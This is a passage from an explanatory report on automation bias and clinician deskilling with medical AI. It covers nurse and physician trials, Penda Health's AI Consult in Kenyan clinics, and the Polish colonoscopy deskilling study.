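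Someone can be aware of automation bias and still suffer from it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's legal duty to make people aware of the bias. They find that the duty falls mainly on the companies that provide AI systems, which does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients a nurse watches at night. Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss how hard it would be to enforce the duty.

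The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not require such plans, and it sets no standard for how well the work must go once a backup takes over. A fail-safe system could therefore satisfy the article even if performance fell below the unassisted baseline when the system failed.

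Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. After a postponement, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original Annex I includes the EU's medical device rules, so the later date applies to much medical AI unless lawmakers change that date.

### Nurses watching for emergencies

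Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested what nurses do when an AI warning system is wrong. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and explained it for a general audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

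Every display showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions:

- the patient's data with no AI assistance
- the data with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the data with AI annotations highlighting the measurements relevant to the patient's condition
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations.

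Nurses' judgement was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Nurses did much worse with misleading predictions even when the data highlighted on the same screen was evidence against them.

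#### What "more than 100% worse" means

The researchers express changes in concern as a percentage of how well nurses without AI distinguished emergency patients from the others. A loss can therefore exceed 100%, which would be impossible if they had counted the share of correct answers.

Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for stable ones. A shift equal to this 4-point gap counts as 100%. If a falsely reassuring prediction lowers the rating of an emergency patient from 7 to 3, judgement on that case is 100% worse, and the nurses rate an emergency as they would normally rate a stable patient. A 120% loss lowers the rating by 4.8 points, to 2.2. An accurate prediction that improves judgement by 60% raises the rating by 2.4 points, to 9.4.

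The researchers' caption can also mean that the percentage is the change in the gap itself. A loss of 100% would then mean that nurses gave both groups the same average rating, and a loss of 120% that they were slightly more concerned about the stable patients. On either reading, the most misleading predictions removed roughly all, or more than all, of the nurses' unaided ability to tell the two groups apart.

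#### Why the nurses did not catch the errors

The nurses missed the AI's errors even on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Human oversight should work best on such cases, because the person is strong where the machine is weak. Yet when the AI's predictions were misleading, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. They were free to ignore the AI and would have done better if they had.

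Further analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not blame laziness. If the prediction has already influenced how nurses read the chart, telling them to try harder or to remember automation bias may not help much. This is one argument for having clinicians decide before they see the prediction.

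The study is limited as evidence about hospitals. Most participants were undergraduates who took part through a course, and no patient depended on their ratings. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show how well experience protects people from AI mistakes. The researchers say that studies have not found that years of experience reliably predict who recovers from such mistakes, and there is evidence of automation bias even among experienced mammogram readers. The figures also come from the best and worst predictions in a set of ten cases, so they show how far judgement can fall, but a hospital would also need to know how often its own tool is that wrong.

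An early-warning tool of this kind would probably not qualify for the US exemption, because it is used for urgent decisions. The study therefore supports the FDA's decision to keep regulating such tools. Its results also mean that regulators reviewing them cannot assume a nurse will correct the tools' errors.

### Joint activity testing

The nurse study applies joint activity testing, which the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. The method treats the people and the machine as one system and measures how well they perform together as the work gets harder. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the aim as finding brittleness, or points where performance collapses under difficult conditions.

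An evaluator collects realistic cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. Intended users then work through the cases with the AI, and also without it if the evaluator wants to know what the AI changes. The evaluator examines the results separately for each level of AI performance, since an overall average could hide a sharp drop at one level.

This comes much closer to testing fail-to-baseline than the usability testing that the FDA mentions. It can also correct a misleading impression left by tests of the software alone. Each technology the laboratory examined performed impressively in isolation, which put organisations under pressure to deploy it, but each joint test then revealed significant vulnerabilities.

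The method takes more resources than running an algorithm on a set of stored cases, because it needs willing professionals, carefully chosen cases and people who can analyse the results. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers are writing software and a guide to make simpler versions possible earlier in development. They concede that no test before deployment can cover every situation, and they advise against relying on patching each error a test uncovers. They would prefer evaluations to focus on helping professionals recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

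A single joint test also provides little evidence about the other conditions. The nursing students had not spent years with the tool, so their ratings without AI show what people can do before they have had time to lose skill. A hospital could repeat the same cases after five years, if the staff did not remember them, and compare the new unaided ratings with the first ones. This would give it a baseline from before long-term use of the tool and another from after. To learn how staff perform during an outage, it would have to test them with the tool off and a normal number of patients, which would test the workflow as well as their judgement.

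### Explanations for a biased model

Criterion 4 rests on the idea that clinicians can spot a bad recommendation if they see the reasons for it. An earlier randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) tested one kind of explanation on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

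Each clinician first diagnosed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and then saw six cases with predictions from an AI model. Three of the six used a standard model with reasonable accuracy, and three used a model the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Real models can pick up similar shortcuts from their training data. For instance, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women are at low risk.

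Half of the clinicians also received explanations in the form of heatmaps, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. A clinician who understood the image could have seen that the model's diagnosis of a lung disease was based on bones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
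|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline for all clinicians) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have brought clinicians back to 73% accuracy.

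Without explanations, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points on average, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If these averages held in practice, overall accuracy would fall below the baseline once the bias affected more than roughly 20% of patients, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%. A bias that affects everyone over 80 could exceed either threshold on a ward with many elderly patients, while the same model might look beneficial in a younger population.

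Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model inferred from them, so clinicians have to supply the reasoning themselves. They may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is sound, although the trial does not establish this.

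The trial shows that displaying the basis for a recommendation, even when that basis is visibly bad, is not enough to make clinicians independent of the recommendation. This does not refute Criterion 4 for the software that criterion exempts, because a program that analyses chest X-rays fails Criterion 1 and is a regulated device whatever explanations it gives. The FDA also asks for a different kind of explanation, such as the text of a guideline and the patient data that match it, which a doctor can check more easily than a coloured patch on an X-ray. A developer who relies on explanations should still have to show that they work when the recommendation is wrong.

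### Physicians trained in AI literacy

Training users is another common remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, so these physicians should have been better prepared than most to question a chatbot.

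The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical references. Half of the physicians were given error-free recommendations, while the other half were given a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

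Physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top-ranked diagnoses were 90.5% accurate with error-free advice and 76.1% accurate with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

The harm from each error was probably larger than these figures indicate, because the group given flawed advice received correct advice on three of the six cases. If they did as well on those three as the other group, their overall score of 73.3% means that they averaged about 62% on the three cases with errors. Some of the physicians also never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with similar proportions in both groups, so the errors did not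 noticeably discourage physicians from using it.

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to the situation in which US law relies on a doctor's review. The cases were not emergencies, and the physicians had about twelve minutes for each, with other references at hand. The FDA's guidance describes similar software, which suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a professional to review and revise, but a general chatbot doesn't necessarily supply the documentation that Criterion 4 calls for. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result does not depend on how often GPT-4o, now an old model, makes them. A newer model would make fewer errors, so its users might have even less practice in catching them.

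#### The missing unaided group

The trial does not show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. Its control group received correct advice from the AI, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of correct advice, which the physicians given flawed advice missed, with any fall below what they would have achieved alone.

In the first section's invented example, clinicians were right in 80% of cases when working alone, 92% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. A trial that compared only correct advice with wrong advice would report a harm of 42 points, of which 12 would be lost benefit and 30 the fall below the unassisted baseline. If clinicians working alone were right in only 50% of cases, the trial would still report a harm of 42 points, although wrong advice would not have lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

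Another trial in Pakistan supports this possibility. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians with AI training who had the same 75 minutes to work on up to six cases, between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with only conventional references scored 42.6%, and those who also had a language model scored 71.4%. Even the estimated 62% on flawed cases looks better than the 42.6% scored without a model. A recommendation with a wrong diagnosis might still contain useful suggestions about evidence or further tests, and the scoring gives credit for these.

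But the comparison between the two trials is weak. Physicians scored 84.9% with error-free advice in one trial and 71.4% with a language model in the other, so the cases, participants or scoring may have differed considerably. The second trial also did not report separate results for cases where the model was wrong. Only a trial with an unaided group working on the same cases could show whether wrong advice is worse for physicians than no advice, and adding such a group would have been straightforward.

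In the second trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must also have disregarded or failed to ask for a good deal of correct advice. Physicians need a way to tell good advice from bad, because making them more suspicious of all advice could reduce the harm from errors but lose more of the benefit.

### Accuracy cues and their own failures

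The same group has since set out to test whether cues about accuracy could provide this. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes two cues for physicians who use ChatGPT-5.1. One states the model's baseline accuracy, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other is a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The entry lists the trial as recruiting, with a start date of January 2026 and a planned enrolment of 50.

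A confidence signal is sensible because a busy physician cannot check every recommendation with equal care, and the signal directs attention to those that most need checking. But the signal can also be wrong, and physicians who learn to rely on it may check a confident answer less carefully than they would have without it.

Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers, and physicians without cues reject half of them. With cues, they reject 80% of the wrong answers that carry a red signal and 20% of those that carry a green one. The total then depends on how many of the errors the signal marks red:

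| Wrong answers marked red | Wrong answers marked green | Errors rejected with cues | Errors rejected without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 62 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 |

With these invented numbers, the cues help only if they mark more than half of the errors red. Even in the first row, where the cues help overall, they do harm in the cases where the signal fails. Physicians reject 6 of the 30 errors marked green, but would have rejected 15 without the cues.

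Whether a signal can fail completely depends on its source. If a language model rates its confidence in its own answers, a false belief can produce both a wrong diagnosis and a high confidence rating. A safety filter has the same problem when it relies on the same corrupted camera as the planner it checks. Using several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same medical text may give the same wrong answer. A check against an outside source, such as a drug database or a laboratory result, would be more independent, but it is available only for some questions.

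A fixed accuracy figure comes from past tests, so it is unaffected when the confidence signal fails. However, it can become inaccurate if the developer updates the model or if a hospital's patients differ from those in the tests. It also doesn't help a physician find the error in a particular case, and reading that the model is right 95% of the time may even give the physician a reason to check less.

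The signal can also disappear, and physicians used to seeing red on doubtful answers could then read an uncoloured answer as safe, much as some clinicians may have interpreted the withheld scores in the later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The display would need to show clearly that the confidence check is not working.

Researchers could use the Lahore group's earlier method to test whether physicians do worse than they would without AI when accuracy cues fail. Some physicians would receive wrong advice with a green signal, some would receive it with the signal missing, and others would diagnose the same cases without any AI. The cues would meet the standard only if the first two groups were at least as accurate as the third, which should consist of physicians who are not yet used to having the AI.

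## An assistant in Kenyan clinics that speaks after the clinician

In the experiments on nurses and physicians, wrong advice shown on the screen from the start caused much of the harm. One possible remedy is to let clinicians decide first and have the AI comment afterwards, as AI Consult does. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic patient record with technical help from OpenAI. Most of its users are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship. They write up each visit as usual while a language model, GPT-4o, checks their notes in the background.

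The best evidence on the tool is a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026). In the trial, 52 of 103 clinical officers had access to AI Consult. Over 14 days of follow-up, treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

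Treatment failures were more common with the tool in the raw figures but less common after adjustment, probably because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

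A large average harm is unlikely, since the trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. However, Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures and did not set a limit on how many extra failures would still count as "no worse". They warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. They also don't report a separate failure rate for visits in which the model was wrong.

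### One visit

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. She then got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps behind such an alert. The clinician types the complaint, the findings or the plan into the record. When she moves on from an important field, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a ringing bell that she may open or leave alone, and red as a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing.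 She can then keep her notes as they are or change them, and if she changes them, the model checks them again.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient, and they found it awkward to take them back. The final version therefore checks the notes at five stages, from the first complaint to the treatment plan. This makes the advice easier to use, but only the first stage is free of the model's influence. By the time a clinician settles on a diagnosis, she may already have asked different questions or ordered different tests because of an alert.

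During the 2025 study, Penda also pressed clinicians to respond to alerts by measuring how often each of them finished a visit with a red alert unresolved and telling them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians whose alerts the system logged but did not display. The measure does not distinguish between correctly rejecting a wrong alert and ignoring a good one. The later trial added no such incentives.

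### What the patient receives when the tool fails

If the model is down, the clinician finishes the visit in the same record, and the patient gets the care the clinician would have given without the model. For a clinician who has just started using the tool, this is the original baseline, but that becomes less certain with time. In interviews by Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, 13 staff members said that an earlier version of AI Consult had reduced the time they spent seeking second opinions. One recalled that clinicians used to walk from room to room to consult a colleague. If that habit disappears, a clinician in an outage has lost part of the old way of working. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and they note that little research exists on what happens when such a tool is withdrawn.

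The trial's control group doesn't settle this either. Its clinicians worked with the tool switched off, but many had probably used the earlier version, which Penda introduced in February 2024. Their results measure unaided performance in 2025, not performance before the tool was introduced.

An outage also has to be visible to clinicians. Early in the 2025 rollout, red alerts did not reliably appear on their screens. During that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts. A clinician who expects warnings and doesn't know the display is faulty is misled when an alert fails to appear, even if the model is right.

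If the model misses an error, the patient gets the clinician's own plan. That matches the unassisted baseline only if the clinician worked as carefully as they would have without the model. Staff safety reports in the 2025 study included three such cases: a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool had not changed the course of these visits. But we can't tell from a safety report whether the clinician would have looked more closely without a second check.

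A false alarm takes up time and can turn a correct plan into a wrong one. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 77% of cases. The panel considered that their decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases.

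Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report how often clinicians followed harmful advice from the earlier version, which gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 67 of those visits (58%). By the review's calculation, they acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

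This gap may partly reflect how the reviewers counted. The researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas helpful advice usually requires extra work. After a wrong endorsement, the patient gets the same treatment as without the assistant, unless the endorsement kept the clinician from noticing the mistake.

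### Fewer rated errors in the 2025 study

Before the trial, Penda and OpenAI studied the automatic version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The analysis covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

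In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). This amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. In the first month, before Penda began its coaching and rankings, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

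Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this question.

Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so in some visits the notes may have improved more than the care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. That trial supports the finding about notes, because its panel was more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Neither study has shown that these improvements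 make patients healthier.

### Whether clinicians learned from the warnings

In the AI group, the share of visits in which the model's first response at any stage was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Among the other clinicians, whose notes the model checked without showing alerts, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Both groups' notes went through the same check, so a change in the model or its instructions can't explain the drop. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before an alert appeared.

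This is encouraging and the opposite of deskilling, but there are other possible explanations. The AI group also received coaching and rankings, which could have improved their work whether or not they learned from the alerts. Some clinicians may have learned what to write to avoid alerts. For instance, missing vital signs trigger a red alert, so a clinician can avoid one by recording them. That may well help the patient, but it is a narrower skill than making better diagnoses. The clinicians also knew that a check was coming, and the study lasted under three months. Only a test with the tool switched off, like those researchers have used in colonoscopy, could show what the clinicians had retained.

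### Deciding first and asking for help

A cognitive forcing function is an interface design that makes people think before they can rely on AI, for example by requiring their answer before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

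A first answer gives people something to compare advice with, but wrong advice can still lead them to abandon that answer. In the dermatology data that Liu analysed, people who had already answered became less accurate after wrong advice.

Another design choice is whether people have to ask for the advice. Nair, Gressel and colleagues found in a large randomised experiment that people who received AI assistance only on request engaged with it more critically, and were misled by wrong advice less often, than people who received it unasked. This evidence suggests that Penda moved in the wrong direction when it replaced the button with automatic checks.

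It had a good reason to do so, because a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no need to press a button. Use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, but Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. Njeri's patient seemed to have an ordinary cold, so his case might never have prompted a request. Higher stakes may not make people ask more often either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice substantially less often when money depended on their answers.

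Even when clinicians asked for the model's advice, they lost much of its benefit. In the safety review of the earlier version, they kept a potentially harmful plan in 362 of the 1,469 visits despite helpful guidance from the model. If a design encourages people to trust their first answer, they will ignore some advice that should have changed it.

Checking advice also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and visits with more alerts took longer. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to question an alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with trained pathology experts, found that they relied more on AI advice when time was short. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, suggested to NPR that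 AI could draft the notes for health workers to edit, so they could see more patients. That might widen access to care, but the AI's judgement would again come before the clinician's, and the extra patients would take up the time needed to check it.

### When silence looks like approval

The main objection to a tool that interrupts only when it finds a problem is that people may come to treat silence as approval. After months with the tool, a clinician may stop rereading prescriptions, assuming that any mistake would have triggered an alert. Omission errors then return, even though the clinician still decides first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and similar monitoring tasks, automation bias has led people to overlook problems that an older, non-AI system failed to flag.

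The first version of Penda's automatic tool displayed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians soon began to wait in case an alert was still on its way. Penda therefore added the green tick, which confirms that the tool is running. The tick helps clinicians tell a clean result from an outage, provided they notice when it is missing. But it is also closer to explicit approval than silence was. Njeri compared the feedback to a superior who says "you're doing okay".

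The model's final colour does contain information about the quality of care, as the physicians' ratings in the 2025 study show:

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Raters found errors in a third of the treatment plans that ended on a green tick, roughly half the rate for plans that ended on red. Anyone who reads the tick as "no mistakes" is trusting it far too much. Clinicians who learn to avoid alerts will also see more ticks, so the temptation to read them that way grows as their work improves.

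An average can hide the resulting harm. Suppose clinicians without the tool make 100 errors in 1,000 visits. The tool flags 60% of errors and clinicians correct half of those, so 70 remain. If reliance on the tick makes clinicians less careful and they make 120 errors before the check, the tool flags 72, they correct 36, and 84 remain. A trial would still find fewer errors than the original 100. But the tool now misses 48 errors instead of 40, and in those cases patients are worse off than without the tool.

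Neither Kenyan study tested for this effect. In the 2025 study, no type of error was more common in the AI group, which is some evidence against a large effect within the first few months. In the trial, clinicians with the tool classified 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for clinicians without it. Omission errors would produce this kind of difference, but Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that the tool had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

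Penda could investigate further with the records it already collects. The model also checks the notes of clinicians who see no alerts, so researchers could take the visits where its first response was green and compare the two groups' rated errors month by month. A growing excess of errors in the AI group would suggest that clinicians had started to rely on the tick. The comparison would be imperfect, because clinicians who have learned how to get a green response will get it on a different mix of cases. Researchers could avoid that problem by using simulated patients. Long-term users would treat cases containing an error the model is known to miss, with the green tick on display, and clinicians who had never used the tool would treat the same cases without it.

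## Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Several colonoscopy studies have measured how well doctors do without an AI after getting used to working with one, which the Kenyan studies did not measure. Some also have records from before the AI was introduced, so they can compare current unaided performance with the original baseline.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and withdraws it slowly, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor usually removes them on the spot. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a German system, EndoMind, that was trained on more than 506,000 labelled images and typically marks a polyp within 130 milliseconds. The doctor decides whether the marked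 spot is a polyp. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it misses polyps that a careless inspection leaves out of view.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later or die of it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas and gives 25% as the recommended minimum adenoma detection rate.

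The adenoma detection rate is only a proxy for cancer prevention, because one tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that flags tiny adenomas already in view could raise the rate without preventing much cancer.

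### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial called ACCEPT. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically, depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform the examinations, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

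The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in about the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software.

| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI was introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
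| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

After the AI was introduced, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If exposure to the AI caused this, the centres did not fall back to their original baseline even when the AI was simply unavailable, and doctors working without it would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than they did before they had it. Detection with the AI on was also below the original baseline, although that difference was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02).

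Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer. Doctors found 6.2 of them per 100 colonoscopies before and 6.3 after. This stable rate is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare and the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

The rate fell at all four centres, but by different amounts. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the larger falls at those two centres, but it explains the overall fall only if results in the first period were unusually good overall.

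### Changes in the patients

All 19 doctors used the AI, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more often male, which should raise it. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the result. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the analysis couldn't fully adjust for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

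The Polish data also lack withdrawal times, or how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas. She also notes that the centres' overall adenoma detection rate without AI was 25.7%, below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

### Lost skill or altered attention

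Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of doctors with decades of experience were unlikely to change much in three months. They use this argument to rule out an unrelated change over time, but it also counts against lost skill as the explanation. They propose a mechanism closer to inattention, in which doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the AI.

An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some support. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. However, the experiment recorded what doctors do while they have the AI, so it doesn't show that they keep the habit when it is off.

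In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor who relies on the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it off.

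That advice is sensible, but the Polish centres were already doing something similar. After they introduced AI, they still did almost half of their examinations without it, and the detection rate in those examinations fell. If the finding is real, working without AI every few days is not enough to maintain the baseline.

A missed adenoma matters equally to the patient whether the doctor lacked skill or attention, but the remedies differ. Doctors who have stopped searching carefully might recover once they know that the AI will not mark anything for them, while those who have lost skill would need retraining. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and say that clinical studies must first determine whether the effect is genuine. They also cite research on airline pilots' loss of manual skill. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University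 of Oslo, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that deskilling has no established solution.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

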